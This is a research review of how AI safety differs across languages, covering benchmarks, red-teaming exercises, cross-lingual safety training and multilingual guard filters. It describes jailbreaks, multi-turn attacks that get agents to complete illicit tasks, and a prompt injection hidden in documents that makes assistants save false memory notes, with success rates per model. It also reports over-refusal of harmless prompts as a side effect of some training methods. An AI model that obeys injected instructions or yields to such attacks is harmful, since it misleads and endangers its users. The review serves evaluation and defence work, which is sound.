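But when the pooled rate is very low, it also sets a limit on each language. With the system prompt, 0.47% of the answers were unsafe, so even if every one of them had been in the same language, the rate there would have been about 3.3%. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests without a system prompt, so no language can have had a rate above about 0.6%. In Arabic and Hindi, Opus 4.6 had refused more than 1%. Opus 5 may therefore have reduced this problem, although the prompts had changed too. (This arithmetic assumes that each language had the same number of prompts.)

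Anthropic attributes the lower rates of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to answers that gave too much practical detail about illegal drugs and eating disorders, often in an attempt to reduce harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, also attributes a slight decline mainly to questions about illegal drugs. If these answers were more common in some languages than in others, that would matter to people who ask about their own drug use or eating disorder in Hindi or Korean.

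### Joint tests by public institutes

In early 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise on whether safety results change with the language of the test. The exercise covered ten languages and included resistance to jailbreaks. They presented it in Paris that February, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies that test AI models.

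The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on the models' safety, which is sensible because the exercise was meant to improve evaluation methods. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, followed in June 2025. Participants came from the three lead countries, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

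The network then turned to agents, which are models that use tools for tasks such as reading files or sending messages. UK AISI, the British institute, describes this as the third joint exercise, after those of November 2024 and February 2025. The network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), divided the work into two parts. Singapore's institute led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise Agentic Testing Evaluation Report* describes the longer-term aim as a common approach to testing the most advanced models in many languages.

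Some agent tests may be easier to grade across languages than written answers. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, a grader can see this in the log of its actions, whatever language the user wrote in. But if the agent does nothing, someone who knows the language has to read its reply to find out whether it refused or misunderstood.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked people from across the Asia-Pacific to look for bias in everyday use of language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes the first challenge, which began in late 2024 and was run with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that specialises in public tests of AI. Participants came from nine countries, and more than 300 people from seven countries took part in an online version. They tested Claude 3.5,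 Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages, in both English and a regional language.

The challenge was mainly about the unintentional threat model, in which ordinary users come across harm without looking for it. To allow for differences in stereotypes between countries, participants from each country helped to choose its three most important concerns about bias before the testing started. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, guidelines for judging the answers should also set the threshold for "harmful" in consultation with people in each country.

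This makes the judgements more relevant to each country but harder to compare. If Thai judges call an answer harmful and Korean judges accept a similar one, the two countries may have different standards. Comparing each country's results in its regional language with its results in English avoids part of this problem, if the same people judge both.

The analysis also treated the languages unequally. The organisers used statistical methods to group answers by topic and measure their sentiment only in English, but they read answers in English and the regional languages to identify themes. Reading is a good way to find subtle stereotypes, which automatic judges often miss, but a poor way to estimate how much more common they are in one language than in another.

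The second challenge tested whether applications built on language models leak data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. Leaks are easier to define consistently across countries than stereotypes, although what counts as sensitive can vary.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, runs a safety test called AILuminate. In a February 2025 press release, it announced that the test was available in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi to follow later that year. In June 2026, it still listed the Chinese and Hindi versions as in development, and its public results covered only English and French. MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* mentions a "limited" Chinese benchmark, so some testing in Chinese exists.

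MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the first full version compares how often a system breaks the guidelines with how often several reference models do, which are among the best open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A relative score can hide a gap between languages. Suppose the reference models and another system all break the guidelines 2% of the time in English and 6% in Hindi. If MLCommons compared the languages separately, the system would match the reference models in both, even though it was three times as likely to break the guidelines in Hindi as in English.

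MLCommons is also drafting a jailbreak benchmark that measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. This measure could mislead too. If a model's safe answers dropped from 98% to 80% in English and from 88% to 80% in Hindi, the model would seem more resilient in Hindi, even though attacks would leave the same share of answers unsafe in both languages. Hindi speakers who weren't attacking the model would also get more unsafe answers than English speakers. The benchmark would therefore need to report the share of safe answers before and after the attack in each language.

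Some newer prompts are written directly in other languages instead of being translated from English. MLCommons chose Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write prompts in Hindi. MLCommons is also developing a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, with native speakers to check them.

### Agents and harmful tasks

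An agent can do harm through its actions, so a weakness in one language could have more serious consequences in an agent than in a chatbot. *MAPS* (2025) is a benchmark that tests the performance and security of agents in different languages. It has 805 tasks, 405 for performance and 400 for security. Each task exists in English and 11 other languages, which makes 9,660 versions in all.

*MAPS* translates only the instructions. The documents, code and tools the agent works with stay mainly in English, as they often would for a Hindi speaker using an international company's software. *MAPS* argues that any gap between languages must come from how well the agent understands the language, since the evidence and correct answers are identical. But a bad translation could also cause a gap, as could switching between a Hindi instruction and an English document.

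*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measured how much of an illicit task an agent completes over a conversation of several messages. A program planned the attack in English and carried it out in English, French, Hindi or Telugu. Higher scores in the table mean the agent completed more of the task.

| Model | English | French | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 67.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
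| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 46.6% |

Changing the language made little difference to Gemini's score and raised Qwen's by at most 5.5 points. The two models differed by about 20 to 25 points. Planning the attack in the target language instead of English changed the scores by at most 2.2 points. Marx and Dunaiski similarly found that long automated conversations worked no better in African languages than in English.

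However, the score depends on both how often an agent refuses and how well it does the tasks it attempts. An agent that refuses less often but makes more mistakes in Telugu than in English could get the same score in both languages. Reporting refusals separately from failed attempts would show whether this happened.

For the same attack step, messages in languages that need more tokens were also less similar in meaning to the English ones (a correlation of −0.94), so the agents may have faced somewhat different attacks in each language. But the researchers measured similarity with a small multilingual model, which may itself have been less accurate in those languages.

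### Instructions hidden in a document

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied a version that targets the notes some assistants keep about a user between conversations. The attacker tries to make the assistant save a false note that will influence it later.

The researchers used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages other than English. They translated the documents but left the hidden instructions in English. The table gives the injection rate, the share of cases in which the attack planted its note. The last two columns give the rate for the second attack after the researchers added protective instructions to the model's prompt, first in a simple version and then in one refined by an automatic optimiser.

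| Model | User Review attack | Actor-Critic attack | With simple protection | With optimised protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 99.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 66.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.5% | 87.5% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

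With an English instruction in the middle of a non-English document, the stronger of two attacks succeeded at least 66% of the time on every unprotected model. GPT-5.5 saved the planted note in two of 200 cases under the weaker attack and 199 under the stronger one. That single failure means the stronger attack must have worked on GPT-5.5 for at least nine of the ten documents in every language.

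For the other models, ten documents per language are too few to rank the languages, since each document changes a language's rate by ten points. The optimised protection was also less reliable than the table suggests. Against another variant of the attack, the injection rate rose to 17.0% on DeepSeek and 55.5% on Kimi but stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini.

### What these tests leave out

The seven languages in Anthropic's tests are all in the top two classes of Joshi's scheme, so none is low-resource. AILuminate's published results cover two of the same languages. Neither test would detect the kind of weakness that researchers have reported in Zulu or Yoruba. Both tests also omit Bengali, which has far more speakers than Zulu or Yoruba.

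Anthropic's separate rates for each language cover only single plain requests. They don't show how Opus 4.6 handles romanised Hindi or Arabizi, or whether a jailbreak that fails in English works in Korean. *Hidden in Memory* doesn't test an English document with a hidden instruction in Telugu, which is the reverse of its own experiment. That case matters because a person checking the document might not be able to read the instruction, while the model could.

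The models change faster than the tests. All three academic studies of agents appeared before Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November. Anthropic could most easily add to the public record by publishing separate rates for the seven languages, because it already runs the prompts in each. Translating its harder English test would take more work, since native speakers would have to check the disguised requests, but it would be more likely to reveal a gap.

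## Does safety training carry over from one language to others?

Safety training in English gives other languages some protection. Models refuse many harmful requests in languages that the training hardly covered. For example, *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that languages other than English made up only 3% of the sample answers Llama 3 learned to imitate. To measure how much protection carries over, researchers have to train copies of one model in different languages and compare them.

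### Teaching a model to refuse again

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, made this comparison in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama models that answered most harmful requests because other people had removed the refusal direction. They then used their own dataset, RefusEU, to teach the models to refuse again. RefusEU pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer, and other models generated all the text.

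Their method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely than they were before training:

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(refusal) ÷ P₀(refusal)) − log(P(harmful answer) ÷ P₀(harmful answer))])

P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability before training, and σ turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. Both ratios are 1 when training begins, so the loss starts at −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If β is 1 and the refusal becomes four times as likely while the harmful answer becomes a quarter as likely, the loss falls to about 0.06.

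The table shows the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer. The better-resourced languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, others | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
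| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every group, but the paper concludes that English isn't enough and that training on all 12 languages works best. That is true of the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones after English-only training. But for the smaller model, training on all 12 languages gave the highest average rate of harmful answers of the four options (3.5%, against 2.5% for English only). NASK, the Polish research institute behind the project, repeats the claim for both models on its project page.

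Even for the larger model, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples, because the 12-language version had 12 times as many examples as the English one. Training on 34,668 English examples would show how much of the improvement came from the extra languages.

Surprisingly, the larger model did worse than the smaller one after English-only training. The language of their answers may explain why. After that training, the small model answered in the language of the question much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the large model nearly always kept to the user's language. The small model may have switched to English, the language in which it had just learned to refuse. An English refusal still withholds the harmful content, but it is a poor answer for someone who can't read English.

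These results probably overstate what English training could do for a model that had never learned to refuse. Meta had already given the original models safety training, and removing one direction may have left most of the refusal mechanism in place. The test prompts also use the same ten attack styles and 14 types of crime as the training prompts. Meta's 8B model gave harmful answers to 34.6% of the Latvian prompts, while the version retrained only in English did so for 6.2%. The retraining probably taught it to recognise this kind of prompt, since fewer than 3,000 English examples are unlikely to have taught it more about Latvian than Meta's whole training did. On two other tests, which measure toxic text, every version scored below 5%, with only minor differences.

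### Do related languages benefit more?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the small model in one language at a time, using the same number of examples for each, and tested every version in all 12 languages. The table shows the share of harmful answers for seven languages that have a close relative among the 12.

| Tested in | Trained in the same language | Trained in a close relative | Trained in English | Average of the nine other versions |
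|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.8% | 2.1% (Portuguese) | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 1.9% (Spanish) | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 3.9% (Czech) | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 4.6% (Slovak) | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 6.1% (Czech) | 3.6% | 12.4% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 18.0% (Latvian) | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 13.8% (Lithuanian) | 6.2% | 19.3% |

Except for Lithuanian, training in a closely related language helped more than training in an average language. But training in English helped more than training in the related language in all seven cases, and more than training in the target language itself in six. A developer who wants a safer model in Slovak would therefore gain more from English examples than from Czech ones, at least with this model and dataset.

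As evidence that related languages have an effect, the paper reports that pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese have similar rates of harmful answers whatever the training language. The rates might be similar simply because the model is proficient in both languages, so they don't show that training in one protects the other. Italian is a counterexample, since training in French or Portuguese left 13% to 14% of its answers harmful, about twice as many as training in German (6.8%) or Slovenian (7.0%).

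How well the model knows the training language seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related. After safety training in Latvian, 35.0% of the model's English answers were still harmful, but after training in English, only 6.2% of its Latvian answers were. The Latvian training examples may also have been worse, since a model wrote them. The results are also noisy. Portuguese training left 23.7% of the Slovak answers harmful and Spanish training only 8.4%, which is hard to explain by anything about Slovak. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the variation in the table is due to chance.

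These languages all have more text available than Zulu or Yoruba, so the experiment can't show whether safety training in English would carry over to a language with very little training data.

### Training on safe answers in the target language

The most direct remedy is to collect or generate safe answers in each language and train on them. Deng and colleagues proposed an early version called Self-Defence, which, as Krasnodębska and colleagues describe it, combined safety data with examples of ordinary tasks. (Several later papers test an unrelated method called Self-Defense, in which a model checks its own answers.)

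Including ordinary tasks in safety training matters because a model that learns only from harmful prompts and refusals can do well by refusing everything. Lim and colleagues measured this with Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They turned real posts from Singaporean forums into prompts, generated the refusals with GPT-4o, and trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to South-East Asian languages.

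The researchers compared three training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a given answer. DPO requires a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) requires only one answer labelled good or bad, so it can also use harmless prompts that have no bad answer written for them. The table shows results on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts not used in training.

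| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on both kinds | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

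DPO reduced toxicity the most, but it also made the model refuse more than two thirds of the harmless prompts, mainly because the training data contained only harmful ones. When KTO was also trained only on harmful prompts, its wrongful refusals rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. RefusEU uses DPO on harmful prompts alone, the combination that did worst in this comparison. Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but such tests are poor at detecting unnecessary refusals. Their small fluency check, with 50 harmless prompts per language, would probably have revealed a model that refused everything, but not one that refused only sensitive questions.

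The Singlish paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but its table shows a fall from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 8.7% figure probably overstates the remaining toxicity. If the model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts and 8.7% of its answers were classified as toxic, at least 8.3% of its answers were refusals that were also classified as toxic. GPT-4o had a list of offensive Singlish terms when it wrote the training refusals, so the model may have learned to repeat such terms while refusing, which would trigger the toxicity classifier.

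Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2.9% after fine-tuning and KTO. Singlish is an easy case for transfer because so much of its vocabulary is English. Someone repeating the work in Hausa would need thousands of real posts and a model that can write good refusals in Hausa.

### The model's English behaviour as a teacher

Other methods start from what the model already does in English. MPO, a 2025 method, uses the "reward gap", which measures how much more strongly a model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MPO as training the model until its gap in other languages matches its gap in the language it handles best. For example, if the gap were 5 in English and 1 in Bengali, training would push the Bengali gap towards 5. An extra term in the objective discourages other changes to the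 model. MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every prompt in every training language.

Qin and colleagues' own method needs only the prompts. They use one model in two roles. The "student" receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The "teacher", a frozen copy of the same model, also receives the English version, along with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Because the model is safer in English, the teacher usually refuses. The training then makes the student's prediction for each token more like the teacher's:

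loss = average over all tokens of *w* × D(student ‖ teacher)

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose for simplicity that the next token can only begin a refusal or a harmful answer. If the student gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 90%, then D = 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.36. If the student's figure rises to 80%, D falls to about 0.04. The weight *w* is large where the teacher gives one token a high probability and the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, so the start of a refusal counts for more than filler words.

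The training prompts were the English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali versions of XSafety. The test covered those four languages and six others. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on MultiJail, with unsafe and garbled answers both counted as failures. It also shows scores on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge.

| Training | Failures, ten languages | Failures, Swahili (not in training) | MMMLU |
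|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 69.5% | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.5% | 50.8% | 17.7 |
| DPO | 8.4% | 53.3% | 41.5 |
| MPO | 11.8% | 14.9% | 47.9 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 4.1% | 48.2 |

Self-distillation was the only method here that made the model much safer in Swahili without any real loss of knowledge. MPO also did well in Swahili and kept the model's knowledge, but the failure rate rose from 14.0% to 22.2% in Bengali, one of its training languages, and from 2.5% to 5.4% in English.

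The competing methods may have been at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning badly damaged the model, cutting its MMMLU score from 48.2 to 17.7, and gentler fine-tuning that included ordinary tasks in the training data might have avoided this. The researchers searched for good settings for each method, but they trained all the methods on prompts from a safety test set.

The English prompt and the instruction to the teacher were both necessary. When the researchers instead gave the teacher a ready-made refusal to copy, failures fell only to 11.6% and the MMMLU score dropped to 18.6. They suspect the student learned a shortcut.

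On Qwen3-8B, failures fell less, from 21.7% to 10.0%, and the Swahili failure rate was still 67.6%. Of the Swahili answers, 61.0% were garbled and 6.7% were unsafe. In one example, the model reasoned correctly in English that a request was harmful and then wrote nonsense in Swahili. So the training taught the model to recognise harm in Swahili, but it couldn't teach the model enough Swahili to write a refusal. The method therefore helps little in languages that a model can't write.

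Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher model may refuse too much. On Llama 3, the student model's failure rate (2.0%) was lower than the teacher's (3.8%), which imitation alone doesn't explain. The student may have become more likely to refuse in general, so how often it refuses harmless questions matters as much as these figures.

### Training only selected parts of the model

A third approach builds on evidence that models use some of the same internal parts to refuse in different languages. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer whose activations depend most on a request's meaning and least on its language. They grouped each layer's activations by request and then by language, calculated a silhouette score for each grouping, and chose the layer where the request score exceeded the language score by the most. This layer is in the middle of the model. In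 early and late layers, activations cluster mainly by language.

They then trained a small classifier on that layer to label requests as harmful or harmless. Finally, they trained the whole model with a version of KTO in which the model's answer depends on both the prompt and the classifier's output. If the middle layer represents a Swahili request much like the same request in English, a classifier trained on English should work for both.

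The safety training covered only English, Chinese and Korean, and the researchers added general examples. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail. Ordinary KTO is the fairest comparison for LASA because their objectives are similar.

| Model | Training | English | Korean | Bengali (not in training) | Swahili (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
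| Llama-3.1-8B | KTO | 1% | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LASA | 0% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4% | 5% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KTO | 0% | 1% | 11% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LASA | 0% | 1% | 5% | 13% |

On Llama, ordinary KTO in three languages already achieved most of the improvement, even in Bengali and Swahili. The main evidence for LASA comes from Qwen in Swahili, where KTO had no effect and LASA reduced the failure rate by 43 points. LASA left more failures on translated requests from HarmBench, a harder set. On Llama, its failure rate there was 16% in Swahili and 17% in Bengali, compared with 15% for KTO in Bengali. Llama's knowledge score outside English rose slightly, from 48.5 to 50.0.

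LASA can't make a model safe in a language the model doesn't understand. The classifier was better at recognising harmful Swahili requests in models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test, though the gains shrank as scores rose. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to the Qwen2.5 models that explains 98.8% of the variation, but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a handful of models from one family, so the close fit is little evidence for the curve's exact shape.

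Two related methods change far less of the model. Miao and colleagues trained only the parameters linked to their safety pathways, less than 1% of the total. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail in five languages from 12.3% to 2.3%. Training the shared safety neurons that Zhang and colleagues had identified lowered it to 3.3%, and MPO lowered it to 7.4%. In Swahili, the pathway method reduced the rate from 14.6% to 2.9%, but the researchers had used Swahili, among other languages, to find the pathways, so this isn't evidence of transfer to a new language.

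Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, gave English no special role. They listed the 5,000 units most associated with harmful requests in each of six languages and kept only those on all six lists, about 0.15% of the units they examined in Llama-3.1-8B. They then restricted the effect of fine-tuning to these units. The average MultiJail rate in English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali fell from 29.4% to 4.35%. Training the shared neurons gave 4.41%, a difference of less than one answer in 1,260. Xie and colleagues report some benefit in languages they hadn't used to find the units, and generally small changes in ordinary ability.

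### Why the methods are hard to rank

The studies report different baselines for the same model. On the Bengali version of MultiJail, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B before the studies' own training is 39% according to Yang and colleagues, 50% according to Miao and colleagues, and 66% according to Xie and colleagues. Different settings, samples or ways of counting confused answers could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues seem to have used only about 100 prompts per language. A method that starts from 66% has much more room to improve than one that starts from 39%, so reductions in the success rate can't be compared between papers.

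The tables comparing rival methods also show signs of mistakes. Xie and colleagues report the same five figures for one rival method on two different test sets, so at least one row must be wrong. Their results for DPO on Llama match those of Miao and colleagues to two decimal places in all four languages that both papers test, although the papers report very different rates for the untrained model. The papers share three authors, so one probably reused the other's figures. Even so, all four internal and teacher-based methods reduced failures on more than one test set, and errors in the comparisons are unlikely to explain reductions this large.

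### Plain requests and adaptive attacks

None of the results above comes from an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, or from an attack that a program has optimised against the trained model. The MultiJail, AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are translations of plain requests. RefusEU's prompts do contain tricks, but in the same ten styles used in training. The Singlish prompts are forum posts inserted into a fixed set of templates.

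A low failure rate on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can keep trying. After self-distillation, Llama 3 failed on 64 of the 3,150 combinations of prompt and language in MultiJail, or 2.0%. In Javanese, the weakest language, it failed on 16 of 315 prompts. An attacker who tried every prompt in every language, without rewording it, would get a failure on at least 16 prompts (5%), the same as in Javanese alone, and at most 64 (20%), depending on how much the failures in different languages overlap. Some of these failures are garbled answers, which would be of no use to the attacker.

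Rewording a request can have a much larger effect. In high-resource languages, Llama-3.1-8B seldom gave unsafe answers to plain requests, but Atil and colleagues' jailbreak template worked almost every time. The model's resistance to plain requests barely predicted its resistance to the template. In Tan and Joty's work on classifiers, most of the gain from adversarial training disappeared under a new search for adversarial examples. Safety training could fail in the same way if the model has mainly learned what the test prompts look like.

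The methods that act on selected parts of a model may also give an attacker a clearer target. With LASA, the answer depends partly on one number from a small classifier. Anyone with a copy of the model could calculate which changes to a prompt lower that number, and search for a wording that does so while keeping the prompt's meaning. The same concern applies to a defence that relies on 0.15% of a model's units. These defences might still hold up well, since an attacker who can only change the text may struggle to shift a signal that depends on meaning. The results on plain requests are not evidence for either possibility.

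To test whether safety training carries over to other languages, researchers could search for prompts that get past the model's refusals, varying the language, script and wording. They would run the same search before and after the training, with the same number of attempts, and would also have to count refusals of harmless requests. If the search succeeded about as often after the training as before, the model would have learned to refuse only plain requests.

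## Can separate filters catch attacks in every language?

A filter is a separate program that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model, so a company can add one without changing the model. An input filter checks the request and can block it before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer, so it can catch harmful content even when the request was disguised. Most jailbreaks disguise only the request, because the attacker needs to read the answer, but an attacker can also ask for the answer in another language or script. *PL-Guard* (2025) describes Meta's Llama Guard as a filter that checks both requests and answers, and lists eight languages that it supports, including Hindi and Thai.

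Developers can make a filter multilingual by training a guard model on many languages, by translating everything into English first, or by comparing each request with known English attacks.

### One harmful request in 10,000

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

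right flags = 0.90 × 100 = 90

wrong flags = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The filter raises 10,089 flags, and only 90 of them (0.9%) are right.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% in English but 5% in Bengali. Somebody who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every five days in English and once a day in Bengali. Anyone reviewing the flags would have to check about 112 for each real attack in English and more than 550 in Bengali. The company could make the filter less strict in Bengali, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests.

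Published scores can hide this problem because test sets contain many harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 58.1% of the harmful prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set, that 95.7% of its flags were right, and that its overall accuracy was 80.8%. These figures imply that about 43% of the prompts were harmful and that the guard wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.3% of the guard's flags would be right. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the guard caught 29.4%.

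### Guard models trained on many languages

Newer guards cover more languages. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 17, and Qwen3Guard's developers claim coverage of 119. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested both guards in 11 languages, using statements that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless statements resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words.

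| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Chinese | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Qwen3Guard flagged the fewest harmless statements in romanised Hindi but missed more than three quarters of the hate, which suggests that it could barely interpret the text. A report on Qwen3Guard's false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. The Hindi statements were clear enough for individual native speakers to classify them with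 92% accuracy, averaged over harmless and hateful statements.

A larger model didn't solve this. The paper reports how well each guard separated hateful statements from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

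The false-alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary requests, because the harmless statements were deliberately difficult. Both guards are meant to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech in general. The researchers all have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops a different kind of filter, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones fail. The differences between languages are still informative, although the statements weren't exact translations of each other.

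### Thirteen training languages for a hundred

Nobody has good safety data in a hundred languages. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to get around this by training a classifier on only 13. To choose them, they translated MultiJail into 100 languages, ran the text through the encoder XLM-R and averaged the activations for each language. An algorithm then sorted the languages into eight clusters with similar averages. They picked one or two high-resource languages from each cluster and trained XLM-R to label prompts in those languages as safe or unsafe.

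They tested the filter on 11 low-resource languages that the safety training had not included. Their measure was the F1 score, which for a classifier combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100 for the larger version of CREST. JailbreakBench, one of the six test sets, contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

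| Language | Average of six test sets | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |

All 11 languages averaged within four points of English, which suggests that the training carried over almost completely. The averages show that CREST recognises many harmful prompts in these languages, but they are weak evidence of how often it would block harmless ones. Some of the test sets, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On JailbreakBench, CREST's F1 in Thai is barely higher than the 66.7 that such a filter would get with a precision of 50% and a catch rate of 100%.

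Training in a related high-resource language worked about as well as training in the target language. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, and one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. The choice of cluster seems to matter less. Training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points in six Indian languages, but training on Chinese was better by only 0.8 points in six East and South-East Asian languages. Training on 13 languages picked at random would show how much the clusters contribute.

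CREST handled mixed-language requests well. It scored 92.5 on the ten-language mixtures by Yoo and colleagues, compared with 90.6 for PolyGuard and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. Those requests are all meant to be harmful, so the scores correspond to catch rates of about 86%, 83% and 62%. The set has no harmless mixed-language messages, so it can't show whether the filters would also block people who mix languages in everyday conversation.

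CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of untranslated prompts. Its larger version scored 56.8, against 75.7 for PolyGuard. Machine translation produced both CREST's non-English training data and most of its non-English tests, so its good results partly show that it can handle translated text. This limitation is common. For example, *AprielGuard* (2025) also used machine translation for its non-English tests because good multilingual test sets are scarce.

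### Six ways to write Bengali

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, tested filters on Bengali as people type it. Their 354 test prompts cover standard Bengali, romanised Bengali, two kinds of mixing with English, misspelt text and regional dialects. They also built a filter that adds helper versions of each prompt, such as one with common romanised words converted to Bengali script, and runs a simple classifier on the original and these versions together.

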